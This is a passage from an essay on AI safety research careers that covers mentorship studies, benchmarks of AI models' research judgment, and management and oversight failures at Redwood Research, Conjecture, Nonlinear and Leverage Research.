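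- A master's or PhD student who already has research skills does a safety project on the side, or between jobs, usually for less than a year.
- Someone has an agenda that no organization wants to pursue but that a funder finds convincing.
- Existing organizations have no room for a capable person.
- A person can't or won't work full time, or wants to live somewhere without a suitable employer.

He also distinguished between doing research and learning to do it, and found that many people who asked him about independent research wanted to learn. He thought that even people with a new agenda should start mentoring others sooner or later, since an agenda worth funding is probably worth more than one person's time. The rest of his advice amounts to replacing the supervision that a solo researcher lacks. He recommended writing a two- or three-page plan, asking someone senior whether it is worthwhile,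 looking for collaborators, and committing to publish a result even if it is negative. He thought joining a program was almost surely better than working alone if the program matched the researcher's interests.

Joseph Bloom's career shows how well a small grant can turn out. He went from a $25,000 grant to building open-source interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine what happens inside an AI model, and then to the UK AI Security Institute. Building tools probably helped him succeed, because a toolmaker gets feedback within weeks even without a boss. Users report bugs, ask for missing features, and stop using the tool if it is useless. Theorists wait longer for feedback. Bloom is only one success, though, and only funders' records can show how common such outcomes are.

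Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund have disagreed about whether researchers are usually more productive alone or at an organization. One had a hunch that most independent researchers get less done than they would at an organization, although many don't have that option, so he set a somewhat higher bar for them. Some of his colleagues thought that independent researchers tend to be more productive, because universities and companies reward the wrong things. Neither side had observed the same people working in both settings.

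### What studies of mentorship have found

Scientists' careers are much better documented outside alignment. The best-known study, *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020), followed nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017, using academic family trees, which are databases of who trained whom.

Famous mentors attract strong students, so simply comparing their students with everyone else's would be misleading. Ma and his co-authors therefore studied mentors who had not yet won a major prize but later would. They compared these mentors' students with the students of other mentors who had similar records at the time. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to reach the top of their fields. Brian Uzzi told Chemistry World that reaching the top meant winning a prize, being elected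 to the US National Academy of Sciences, or ranking in the top quarter of one's field by citations.

The design is clever, but it can't fully separate training from selection, because matching works only on what databases record. A scientist on the way to a great discovery and an exceptional student may recognize each other's ability in conversation, years before either has the publications to prove it. Prizewinners can also help former students in ways other than teaching, such as nominating them for prizes. The effect of the mentoring itself is therefore probably smaller than two to four times.

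More importantly, all these students had a mentor. The study compares excellent mentors with good ones and includes no one who trained themselves, so it doesn't estimate the harm of going without a mentor.

Another of its results fits Wentworth's view surprisingly well. The students who did best studied their own topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors. They apparently learned how to do research more than what to work on. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that mentors pass on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down, and do so best face to face. The study didn't test that explanation, but if it is right, a solo researcher who read every paper in the field would still miss this knowledge.

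Mentoring also seems to matter well beyond the first years of training. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, analyzed 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical fields, who had trained both as graduate students and as postdoctoral researchers. Their later success was more strongly associated with their postdoctoral mentors than with their graduate mentors. Selection is a problem here too, perhaps a worse one, because the heads of good laboratories choose postdoctoral researchers by what they achieved in their PhDs. Still, these researchers already had doctorates when they worked with their postdoctoral mentors, while many early-career alignment researchers have had only a few months of mentoring when they consider working alone.

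The mentor needn't be a veteran, however. *The role of mentorship in protégé performance* used a genealogy of mathematicians to count how many students each mentor's students went on to train. The students that prolific mentors took on in the first third of their own careers later trained 29% more students than expected, while those they took on in the last third trained 31% fewer. Training many students is a narrow measure of success, and these mentors were already established enough to have students. But the result gives some support to Hobbhahn's belief that fairly junior people can mentor well.

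### Can an AI assistant replace a mentor?

A researcher who works alone can now ask an AI model at any hour whether an experiment makes sense, which wasn't possible in 2019. On some questions, the models are better than most colleagues. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. The model chose each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate coding agent ran it. *TasteVal* then compared the model's work with the best attempt by a human expert on the same problem. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, was equivalent to an expert with 2.3 times as much computing for experiments, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run.

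Some alignment problems also suit automated researchers, because success is measurable. In August 2026 Anthropic called reducing failures such as deception a natural testbed for automated alignment research. Many of these failures already have public benchmarks, so researchers can tell whether a method worked without relying on fallible human judgment.

In both cases, somebody has already chosen the problem. It is harder for a mentor to look at a plan and say that it isn't worth six months. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested AI models on this kind of judgment, using pairs of proposals for experimental safety research. Ten researchers from MATS and a Berkeley research center scored proposals that an AI model had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. *TASTE* uses the 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal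 at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Baig, Joren and Benton think future models could close the gap, and Fable 5 already reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions.

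Before filtering, the human judgments that Baig and colleagues collected agreed with those of other researchers 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after, which is no better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgments in which a researcher was still strongly confident after discussing the proposals, and requiring a clear gap in scores also helped. The raters had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety and spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. A junior researcher shouldn't give much weight to a single quick opinion from someone with similar experience. An adviser is more useful if they have thought carefully about the plan and will say when they aren't sure.

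TASTE also measures how well models agree with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. A model with good taste could therefore score badly if the researchers were wrong. An early-career researcher would have no way of knowing whether this had happened, and the scores give them little reason to trust a model over a thoughtful human.

The models taking the test focused too much on how well a proposal answered its question, an error that is particularly bad for someone working alone. The AI model that wrote the proposals had started each one from a question, and Baig and his co-authors asked the judges not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. The models' explanations suggested that the question still drove 42% of their predictions when both proposals answered the same one, but only 5% when the proposals answered different ones. When the question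 was left out, accuracy on 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A researcher who asks an assistant whether a plan is good will normally explain the plan's purpose, and the assistant may judge how well the plan serves that purpose when the purpose is what needs challenging.

Evidence from other fields is similar but less consistent. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. For *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from research available in 2025, then compared them with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. That seems to contradict Hall and Myers, but predicting what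 a community will do next is a different task from designing a good study, and a community can be wrong about what deserves attention.

For now, an assistant can help a lot with errors that surface late. It can find the bug in the scoring script or suggest a better control experiment the same evening. It is much less reliable at stopping a weak project before it starts. Because it speeds up everything afterward, a researcher with poor taste can now finish several weak projects in the time one used to take. It also can't replace someone who knows a researcher's work, has the trust of fund managers, and will vouch for the researcher. Möhn had no such person when he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund.

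## What goes wrong when first-time managers run a research organization?

A founder with staff avoids the isolation that Richard Möhn suffered in Kagoshima, but has to manage people, often for the first time. The most common mistake is undermanagement, which means giving staff too little direction and feedback to do good work. Even kind, clever and hard-working founders make it, usually without noticing.

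### How undermanagement develops

If a founder has eight junior researchers, and each needs an hour of conversation a week plus an hour of the founder's time to read their code or results, supervision takes sixteen hours a week. The founder also wants to do research, which is probably why they started the organization, and has to interview candidates, raise money and handle contracts. When a grant application is due, supervision is the easiest thing to postpone, because junior researchers rarely complain. After a month of this, the staff have almost as little supervision as solo researchers, but everyone assumes that somebody is checking their work.

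Founders have a heavy workload even before they have staff to manage. One MATS alumnus who co-founded the startup Coordinal spent much of a year applying unsuccessfully for grants, building demonstrations, closing a $125,000 investment and incorporating the company. He then parted from two co-founders in about four months.

Hiring often makes the problem worse. Founders of a new organization recruit people they know, who tend to be about as experienced as they are. Senior researchers have better offers and may not want to work for someone with a shorter record. So the founder ends up with a staff who all need supervision and can't supervise one another.

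A founder whose research taste is still developing may choose a project that is too big, take too long to see that it is failing, and then start another. Changing direction is normal in research, and refusing to change would be worse. But a change that would set two people back a few weeks can put fifteen people out of work if the founder hired them for the old plan.

Somebody senior at a university or a large company would eventually ask why so many people in one group had left. A small nonprofit has only its board to ask this, and most boards meet a few times a year and hear mainly from the founder.

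These problems have different causes. Managers lack time mostly because the organization is small, and a veteran with eight staff and no administrator would have the same problem. Hiring someone to run operations helps a lot. Choosing too large a project and expanding before it works are mistakes of inexperience, which an operations manager can't fix. Poor feedback can come from small size or inexperience, since a founder may lack the time to give good feedback or may never have learned how. All-junior hiring also reflects the field's shortage of supervisors, and a weak board is a failure of oversight.

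### Does better management improve results?

Good evidence comes from ordinary startups. In *When does advice impact startup performance?*, Chatterji, Delecourt, Hasan and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment in which 100 founders of Indian technology companies advised one another. Some got advice from founders who held regular meetings, set goals consistently and gave staff frequent feedback, and others from founders who managed informally. Two years later, the first group's companies were 28% larger and 10 percentage points less likely to have failed. Founders who had an MBA or had been through an accelerator didn't respond to the advice.

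That is a large effect for such a small intervention, and the habits involved are the ones an overloaded founder drops. It suggests that a peer can quickly teach first-time managers some of what they lack.

Management matters in large companies too. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert, Mahajan and colleagues arranged free management consulting for randomly chosen plants of Indian textile firms. Productivity rose 17% in the first year because quality and efficiency improved and inventories shrank. But an alignment group can't count its defects every day, as a textile mill can.

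The evidence on laboratories is weaker. In *Doctors Without Orders* (2005), Geoff Davis reported that, in a large survey of American postdoctoral researchers, those with more structured oversight published more and had fewer conflicts with their advisers. This may be partly because well-organized people choose well-organized laboratories.

None of these studies measured whether people were working on the right question, and a well-run group can still pick a useless one. Good management probably helps a research group answer its question sooner and also recognize sooner that a project has failed, which would have saved Redwood Research a great deal.

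### Redwood Research

Redwood is a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems that may be working against their developers. It began alignment research in mid-2021 with six or seven staff. Nate Thomas, the chief executive, had a PhD in physics and some published papers on machine learning. Buck Shlegeris, the chief technology officer, had been a software engineer and spent two years as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $10 million in 2021, when there was little to judge it by except its founders' reputations, and another $10 million in 2022.

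Redwood Research's founders planned to double the technical staff every six months. At that rate, six people would become 96 in two years, and about half the staff at any time would have been there for less than six months. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, Shlegeris and Greenblatt explain that the plan seemed sensible because money was plentiful, talented people were applying, and the founders expected to become better than others at managing large amounts of safety research. Shlegeris now calls the plan foolish. Redwood did double by January 2022, and had about 20 people by the middle of that year, many of them interns.

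Redwood's research wasn't ready for so many people. In late 2021, Redwood's leaders decided their first project had gone well and split the organization between that project and a second line of research. Shlegeris now thinks they judged this too early and that the project went surprisingly badly. He wishes they had assumed their first attempt would be poor and chosen a month-long project, so they could learn from the whole process and move on.

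Redwood also overstated the first project's results when it announced them. Several people objected, and Redwood published a correction and an apology. Shlegeris says he felt pressure to project strength because Redwood was competing with Anthropic for recruits.

The second line of research did little better. In December 2022, Redwood was running a program that brought in 30 to 50 junior people to work on it. During a week's break, Shlegeris thought about whether the approach made sense and became much more pessimistic. Ryan Greenblatt, now Redwood's chief scientist, recalls that they had serious doubts before the program began.

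#### The anonymous critique

In March 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood. They partly blamed its lack of senior machine-learning researchers for two disruptive changes of direction, each of which led to several people losing their jobs. The most experienced machine-learning researcher on staff had spent four years at OpenAI, which the critics compared to having just finished a PhD. Two outside researchers with stronger records advised Redwood part-time. The critics had heard that many projects in the winter program failed predictably because participants had too little mentoring.

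About ten people had left by then, some through layoffs. The critics also reported burnout, abrupt dismissals and trial periods of up to four months. One former contractor wrote that they first learned their contract was over from an automated email, but after talking to Shlegeris they attributed this to a communication problem.

The critics found Redwood's output underwhelming for about $21 million in funding. They considered its best paper no more impressive than one written mainly by two independent researchers, or another by two PhD students, though they admitted that they had picked the best work from outside Redwood for comparison. They also estimated that Redwood had received 3.5 times as much funding as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at Berkeley, and didn't believe Redwood had produced 3.5 times as much.

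That ratio appears too high. About a third of Redwood's money paid for Constellation, an office it shared with several other organizations. Redwood's own work cost about $6.6 million a year, a little over twice the Berkeley group's $3 million. The critics noted that the two groups had similar numbers of people working on alignment. Redwood still looks expensive, but much of the difference comes from paying staff two or three times what a university would.

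Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, objected to the critics' method. He argued that almost any ambitious project that fails will look obviously doomed afterward, and said people had told him not to attempt some of his own most successful ones. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem and executed it badly. After the first paper, the team spent several months on simpler versions before giving up, when one or two months should have been enough. This was partly because they didn't know the literature and got stuck for weeks on a standard problem. Steinhardt also rated Shlegeris as highly as a research scientist at a top university, and some of the critics revised their opinion of him.

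Steinhardt's account is less harsh than the critics', but it also supports having a more experienced research lead. Such a lead would probably have recognized the standard problem and stopped the work sooner.

Thomas also replied. He disagreed about which of Redwood's results mattered most, and said that the team had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before starting. But he accepted much of the criticism of its management. He wrote that the most important error was trying to grow too quickly, before Redwood knew what kind of research it wanted to produce. He said this had strained leaders who were fairly new to management and had given some staff an unexpectedly bad experience.

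Thomas also said that Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra had warned him several times about growing without a clear plan. Karnofsky sat on Redwood's board and was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked. Thomas had worried that waiting for clarity would slow Redwood's learning and deny people the chance to contribute.

Redwood's leaders were inexperienced but not isolated. They shared an office with their main funder, and people above them noticed the problem. Oversight failed because the warnings didn't stop the hiring. A funder that gives advice without attaching conditions relies on a first-time manager to recognize good advice, which inexperience makes difficult.

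#### Shrinking and growing again

Redwood kept shrinking through 2023. Shlegeris and Greenblatt attribute this to a mixture of people choosing to leave and leaders encouraging them to go. Some had joined for research that Redwood was abandoning, while others stayed for a new project that couldn't make good use of them. Redwood had four full-time staff by the time it wrote its first paper on AI control, the work it is now best known for.

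That project took an average of two or three people about four months. Shlegeris attributes part of the speed to luck, because the first experimental setup happened to be convenient. Greenblatt thinks it also helped that very few people owned the project, so nobody spent long waiting for anyone else.

The leaders then seriously considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies, which they thought might be the best place to put the work into practice. When staff asked how secure their jobs were, the answer was "not at all." Thomas moved out of day-to-day leadership, another colleague left for Anthropic, and eventually only Shlegeris and Greenblatt remained. They decided to continue and started hiring again. When they recorded the conversation, around August 2025, Redwood had 12 full-time employees.

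Some of the earlier problems recurred in a follow-up to the control paper, which took 16 or 17 months, about four times as long as the original. Shlegeris blames divided attention, inexperienced staff and an experimental setup that he should have improved before so many people started using it. People also kept joining and leaving the project. He is fairly happy with the result, and says that many of those researchers have since become much better and now do productive work at Redwood. They learned by doing, in an organization whose leaders had also learned something by then.

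Redwood's funder, Coefficient Giving, is now confident in it. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), two of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years so that Redwood could expand. That is over three times the total funding the critics knew Redwood had received by 2023.

### Conjecture

Conjecture, a London company, started in late 2021 with three founders and a plan to pay for alignment research by selling products. It raised about $10 million from investors and grew from four employees to at least 22 in just over a year.

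Conjecture's founders had some management experience. Gabriel Alfour had run a cryptocurrency software firm with more than 30 staff. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, and Sid Black had helped found EleutherAI, an online collective that built and released language models. But the founders lacked a record of leading alignment research, which running a software company doesn't provide.

In 2022, Conjecture ran Refine, an incubator meant to turn newcomers into independent researchers with their own agendas. Judging by its organizer's retrospective, it didn't achieve this.

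In June 2023, the critics of Redwood also criticized Conjecture. They thought its published research, taken together, fell below the standard of a single workshop paper, and that its hypotheses were unclear and its evidence selective. Conjecture had changed its research agenda in late 2022, after about eight months, and many of the people who had worked on the old one left. The critics thought the company had grown before finding a direction that justified it, and that its leaders had become too busy to mentor anyone. They recommended that Conjecture stop hiring junior staff, and perhaps shrink, until it found such a direction.

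Unlike Redwood's donors, Conjecture's investors would eventually want a return, and the critics feared that this would push the company toward making AI more capable. They questioned Leahy's trustworthiness and accused the company of describing itself differently to different audiences. Some of this criticism relied on confidential sources, so readers could not check it. The critics also reported that the company's secrecy policy gave only the chief executive access to every project. This limits the spread of dangerous results but makes it harder for staff to notice when a colleague's project is going wrong.

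Conjecture's leaders called the critique a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point. They agreed that the research had been weak and said they had already acknowledged this publicly, but objected that the critics had focused on plans the company had since abandoned. They believed that much of the material came from confidential discussions with funders. The critics denied this and said that over 90% of the critique rested on public information and their own impressions. Its leaders also suspected that the critics were motivated by a disagreement about strategy, because Conjecture opposed the big AI companies more strongly than many people in the Bay Area did.

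A commenter who had talked to current and former Conjecture staff thought its critics were much too confident. He argued that an organization making long-shot bets will have little to show until one succeeds, so outsiders should judge it by how it works. He thought Conjecture had reacted sensibly to a slow first project by switching to research sprints of about two weeks. Staff also told him they expected to learn more that was useful for a career in alignment there than on an unrelated team at Google.

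The critics answered that $10 million and a team of twenty was a lot to commit to speculative research. They were willing to be patient with the Alignment Research Center because its theory team had only three people and a leader with a strong record, but they would have been disappointed in it too if it had been ten times larger. Their objection seems right. The long odds of this research are a good reason to give a few people several years, but they don't justify starting with twenty people before anyone knows what they should work on.

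The critique led to few visible changes at Conjecture. The critics softened their tone and refined their advice about who should work there. The company's growth had already slowed in 2023, which the critics attributed to difficulty raising money. Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers who had left, co-founded Apollo Research, so at least some of the experience gained at Conjecture benefited the field. Leahy remained chief executive until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

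### What does Redwood's recovery show?

Redwood's later success is only partial evidence against its critics. They underestimated what Shlegeris and Greenblatt could do, and Redwood recovered without the senior machine-learning researchers they had proposed recruiting. But it did its most influential work after most of its staff had left, with people it already had.

The critics' account of how Redwood was run has held up well. Thomas accepted its central points within days, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt are in some ways harsher than the critics. Greenblatt says they made many mistakes because they generally weren't very good researchers at the time. They had poor instincts about when to give up and how to try a small version first, and he doesn't think a blog post on research methods would have fixed this.

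It is less clear than the critics believed that a senior hire would have helped. Redwood nearly recruited Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah, but both chose to work at AI companies. Shlegeris thinks either would have made the larger organization work far better. Greenblatt cautioned him that Perez was also less experienced in 2022 than in 2025, and would have had to be very opinionated to change Redwood's course.

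A better explanation is that the leaders learned from their mistakes. They now prefer simple methods, small projects and clear ownership, which fits this explanation. But people who have succeeded tend to find lessons in their earlier failures, and some of the success was luck. Shlegeris himself is unsure what the general lessons are, apart from working out what you want to do before hiring people to do it.

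Redwood's leaders had time to learn only because it had enough money to survive. Its first control paper appeared about two and a half years after it started. A group on the one-year starter package that Marius Hobbhahn proposed would have run out of money in mid-2022, with a disappointing first project and no reason for anyone to renew its grant. Redwood had instead received $20 million from a funder that knew its leaders well. Many founders who fail might also have recovered with two more years of funding, though nobody can say how many.

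Money alone clearly wasn't enough for Redwood to recover, since Conjecture had $10 million and didn't recover in the same way. Redwood's funding may also have made things worse at first. With only $1 million, it couldn't have hired so many people before it knew what they should do, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt might have reached their small, productive team sooner. The early grants helped by giving a few able people several years of security, but they also paid for a large staff that the leaders then had to dismantle.

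Learning to manage Redwood took a lot of money and staff time, and the people who provided them didn't always benefit. Redwood's own operations had received about $14 million by early 2023, enough for 28 to 56 of the five-person, six-month trials that Hobbhahn suggested. Some of the staff who left had lost a year or more to unsuccessful projects. If the control work matters as much as its funder believes, it may still have been well worth the money and time. But that funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has backed Redwood since 2021, so its new grant isn't independent evidence that the work matters.

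The grant also brings back Redwood's 2021 problem of having more money than its current staff would need. However, its leaders now have a research agenda and years of practice, and Coefficient Giving encourages groups to spend on computing and higher salaries as well as on more people. When Greenblatt asked what Redwood's biggest future mistakes might be, Shlegeris's answer included both scaling up and failing to scale up.

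## What has happened at small organizations with little oversight?

Redwood's staff had some protection even while its managers were making serious mistakes. Redwood paid well, its main funder had a seat on its board, and someone who fell out with a manager could talk to people in the same office who worked for somebody else. Staff at some smaller organizations in and around AI safety have had much less protection.

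### What usually restrains an employer

An employment contract sets pay, duties and notice in advance, so neither side can later remember them differently. Payroll leaves a record that tax authorities can check, and makes it harder to avoid protections such as the minimum wage. An independent board can overrule or dismiss a director. A complaints route lets employees report a problem to someone other than the person causing it. Colleagues outside the organization can tell a newcomer that a request isn't normal, which helps most in a first job, when the newcomer has nothing to compare it with.

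A new organization often lacks several of these checks. Two founders with one assistant have no personnel department, and their board may consist of themselves and a friend. This usually does little harm, because an unhappy assistant can leave.

The danger grows when it is hard to leave. Suppose the assistant earns $1,000 a month in cash, lives in a house the founders rent, and travels on tickets they buy. To quit, the assistant must find a home, a flight and an income at about the same time, with perhaps a few thousand dollars saved. The founders may also be the only people who can provide a reference. Alignment employers look for candidates who have worked with someone the employer trusts, so a bad reference can hurt the assistant's career for years.

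This can happen without the founders intending or even noticing it. An assistant who can't afford to quit agrees to an unwelcome task, the founders mistake this for enthusiasm, and they ask for more next time.

### The Nonlinear dispute

Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded Nonlinear in 2021 to fund and start AI safety projects. Between late 2021 and mid-2022, two staff members lived and traveled with them and Spartz's brother Drew, moving between rented houses. One was Nonlinear's operations manager and the founders' personal assistant. The other was in Nonlinear's incubator for new organizations. Both have remained anonymous.

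Ben Pace works at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. He heard complaints about Nonlinear in March 2023, when Woods and Drew Spartz visited an office Lightcone ran, and published an investigation that September. He had interviewed 10 to 15 people, read many documents, and talked to the founders for about three hours. He told readers that much of his material came from a search for negative information, and asked them to allow for that. The work took about 320 hours (Pace, 2023, *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation*).

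Pace concluded that the two were paid very little, were not legally employed, were very isolated, and had good reason to fear retaliation if they complained. He was 85% confident that they had depended on their bosses more than staff did at any other organization he knew of in the field.

In December 2023 Nonlinear answered with a rebuttal of more than 70,000 words, including messages, payment records and extracts from job interviews. Nonlinear called the accusations almost entirely false, misleading or exaggerated, and stressed that they came from two of the 21 people who had worked there. Ozy Brennan, a blogger who read the whole rebuttal, compared it with Pace's account and found that the two accounts agreed on the general outline of events and differed mainly on whether those events were bad.

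### Pay and legal status

Both sides agree that the two staff members received $1,000 a month plus housing, food and travel, and that neither staff member was surprised by this. Pace wrote that the operations manager had a verbal agreement for pay equivalent to about $75,000 a year. Nonlinear replied that it had given her a written contract for the stipend and expenses, and that it had estimated the package at around $70,000 but never promised that the costs would add up to that. The founders thought she had a very good deal because she stayed in villas, went on excursions, and could save her entire stipend. When the incubator participant later asked for cash instead, Nonlinear let her choose her pay, and she chose $72,000 a year.

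Employers usually spend more on an employee than they pay that person. Brennan found that about a quarter of Nonlinear's spending on the operations manager went on flights, a car, a laptop and a phone, which she needed for her job. Another third was rent. The figures for the other staff member included rent for rooms she wasn't using, and they didn't add up correctly. Even accurate figures would have overstated how much freedom the package gave the staff, because they couldn't use benefits such as a boat trip to pay the deposit on an apartment.

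The two sides also disagree about whether Nonlinear paid on time. Nonlinear says it did. Brennan points to Nonlinear's own screenshots, which show the participant's April stipend reaching her bank in mid-June and her May stipend in July. Nonlinear had sent the April stipend on time, but verification seems to have delayed it.

Pace wrote that Nonlinear never legally employed either person. Woods called this misleading because Nonlinear had not yet incorporated, and she said startups normally begin work before incorporating. Woods had asked the operations manager, Nonlinear's first hire, to set up the legal entity, but the manager didn't finish it in her five months there. She was therefore responsible for building the structure that should have protected her.

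Brennan identified two existing organizations that could apparently have employed the staff in the meantime: Spartz's own foundation and Nonlinear's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds a project's money and handles its legal duties. A commenter under Brennan's review argued that the two workers were really employees, and that $1,000 a month was well below the minimum wage in Puerto Rico, where the group spent part of its time. Brennan, who isn't a lawyer, also thought the arrangement probably broke minimum-wage law.

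The incubator participant's position was even less clear. She had joined the group as a traveling companion and gradually started working for it. In *All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies*, Pace recalls Woods telling him that she, Spartz and Spartz's brother would each give a different answer about when the participant became an employee.

### Living with the founders

Pace wrote that the staff "were not able to live apart from the family unit". Nonlinear answered that the participant had spent two of her four months as an employee living or working elsewhere, and that the operations manager's boyfriend had joined the group for two of her five months. Nonlinear had also encouraged the staff to invite friends and family. Brennan reports that an average of seven people lived in the house, so the two were hardly isolated.

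Pace apparently meant that Nonlinear had refused to pay for separate lodgings, which Woods didn't dispute. The staff could have rented rooms themselves, but that would have used up most of their $1,000.

Many of the visitors came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has supplied much of AI safety's staff and money. Woods encouraged the participant to spend less time with local bartenders and more with prominent people in the field. Nonlinear says this was a reply to the participant's question about how to have more impact. Brennan noted that Nonlinear had mostly shown that it didn't isolate the staff from effective altruists, but that the staff may have been complaining about isolation from everyone else. A visitor who hopes to work with the founders may also be reluctant to tell an employee that the founders are behaving badly.

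Woods and Spartz were the employees' bosses, housemates, friends and mentors, and these roles conflicted. When the participant worried about money, Woods advised her as a friend on how to worry less, although Woods was also one of the people paying her. The operations manager's job included organizing outings while the others enjoyed themselves, yet Nonlinear counted these outings among the benefits of working there.

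Pace reported that the employees did all the cleaning and tidying because the founders considered the employees' time less valuable than their own. Nonlinear produced interview transcripts showing that the operations manager had agreed to this work before she took the job, and Brennan criticized Pace for leaving that out. Nonlinear also says that assistant work took about 10% of her time, according to her own records, and that she had two paid hours a day for professional development.

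Her job also involved driving, which she couldn't do when Nonlinear hired her. The founders and Drew Spartz taught her, but she couldn't get a license in Puerto Rico, so she drove without one. Pace suggested that she had risked jail, but she had risked only a small fine. Woods says that nobody pressured her to drive and that Nonlinear would have paid for taxis. Brennan believes that Woods didn't mean to pressure her, but doubts that the employee had a realistic alternative in a rural area with unreliable taxis.

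Woods also asked the incubator participant to bring back ADHD medicine from a trip to Mexico. Nonlinear considers this a small request for legal medicine from a pharmacy, and says it dropped the matter when it learned that a prescription would be needed. Brennan points out that carrying the medicine across the border without a prescription is a felony, but thinks Woods probably didn't know that. Pace's sources said the request included recreational drugs, which Nonlinear denies. In an ordinary workplace, an employee could have asked a colleague about such a request before traveling.

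### Who owned the project, and who could complain

Pace wrote incorrectly that the participant was the only person to go through Nonlinear's incubator. Woods told Brennan that five people had. According to the rebuttal, six people besides the participant went through it, and all six reported good experiences.

The participant was working on a fund with a budget of about $240,000 and thought of it as her own organization. She told Pace she quit after learning that the money would stay in Nonlinear's bank account. Nonlinear says that it had told her in writing she was a project manager, and that she left because she wanted complete control.

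Brennan took no side on who owned the fund, but found her belief reasonable. The head of an incubated organization often reports to a fiscal sponsor and keeps the money in the sponsor's account, but still runs the project. Nonlinear had also told her that the fund might become independent within six months. A signed one-page agreement on who controlled the money and what would happen to it if she left might have prevented the quarrel.

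Pace objected most strongly to what he saw as the silencing of people who had been hurt. He thought many of Nonlinear's other practices were forgivable. He had once worked without a legal structure himself while depending financially on a co-founder. He thought teams could still try such arrangements, but not all of them at once.

After the participant left, Woods warned her to stop attacking Nonlinear. Nonlinear's own paraphrase of the warning is that Woods would otherwise have to tell her side, which would end the participant's career. Nonlinear argues that anyone may answer false rumors, and that it hadn't retaliated during a year and a half of criticism. That defense is fair if the rumors were false, but a former employee who gets such a warning from someone much better connected may also keep quiet about things that are true. Brennan declined to judge whether the staff had good reason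 to fear retaliation, but condemned Woods for publishing private information about one of them.

The two had nowhere reliable to take a complaint. The Centre for Effective Altruism has a Community Health team that hears concerns about people and organizations in the movement. Pace thought it worked more like an official rumor network than like the police, because it hears a lot but can seldom act. Four of his interviewees would talk only if he promised not to share their information with the team, and some feared that sharing it would hurt their chances of funding. A reader objected that the public rarely hears about cases the team handles well.

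### Was the investigation fair?

Nonlinear learned of the planned article less than a week before it appeared. The founders asked for another week to gather evidence, and threatened to sue for libel when Pace refused. He had already agreed on a publication date with his sources, who were afraid of retaliation. Spencer Greenberg, a longtime member of the community, saw a draft the day before publication and warned that it contained errors. Pace corrected some of them. Two hours before publication, Greenberg sent messages contradicting another claim, and Lightcone decided it was too late to change the article. Pace later paid the two former staff members $5,000 each.

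One critic argued at length on the Effective Altruism Forum that admitting to a one-sided search doesn't make it fair to publish the result. Lightcone's staff had spent about a thousand hours in total on the matter but only three on the final call with the founders, even though just five people had witnessed most of the disputed events. The critic described an anonymized version of the case to three journalists, two of whom employed the critic. One would have delayed publication, another said the decision would depend on what evidence the group could quickly provide, and the third warned against promising sources a date. Pace admitted that he had little experience with such investigations. After the rebuttal, he said he would check the two or three claims in it that most contradicted his own and publish what he found.

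The rebuttal also has faults. Brennan found that Woods often put quotation marks around paraphrases, which made Pace and the operations manager sound more extreme than they had been. In one place, Woods presented Pace's own impression of Nonlinear as something the operations manager had said.

An extra week would probably have removed several of Pace's errors, and Nonlinear had good reason to be angry about them. But Nonlinear itself confirms the small cash stipend, the shared house and the missing legal entity, which show how dependent the staff were. The remaining disputes are mostly about what people said in private, how much pressure they applied and what they intended.

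Nonlinear says that its employees now all work remotely and no longer live with the founding group, and that it won't use the same pay arrangement again. Those changes remove much of the employees' dependence, but they don't give anyone outside the founding group the power to overrule it.

### Experienced founders, inexperienced staff

Nonlinear's founders were experienced. Spartz had, by his own account, been building organizations for 24 years, and Woods had co-founded a charity in 2013. Brennan stressed that the problems at Nonlinear were not the understandable mistakes of people forming their first organization. A funder's rule against first-time founders would not have excluded Nonlinear.

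The inexperienced people in this case were the two employees. Both accounts suggest that they had worked too little to know what was normal, and the founders' record may have made it harder for them to trust their own doubts. They were also somewhat isolated from people unconnected to the founders' circle. Lack of oversight seems to have mattered most, because with an outside director or an ordinary payroll, the founders would have had to settle questions they left open for months.

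### Leverage Research

Leverage Research, a nonprofit founded in 2011, was also close to effective altruism, though it worked mainly on psychology and social theory, not alignment. By the end of its first phase in 2019, it was part of a group of connected organizations.

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research, published a very critical account of her time there, which readers discussed on LessWrong under the heading *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021), an anonymous post from about the same time, described a group that believed it had the only plan that could save the world. Many members considered their leader, Geoff Anders, one of the best theorists alive.

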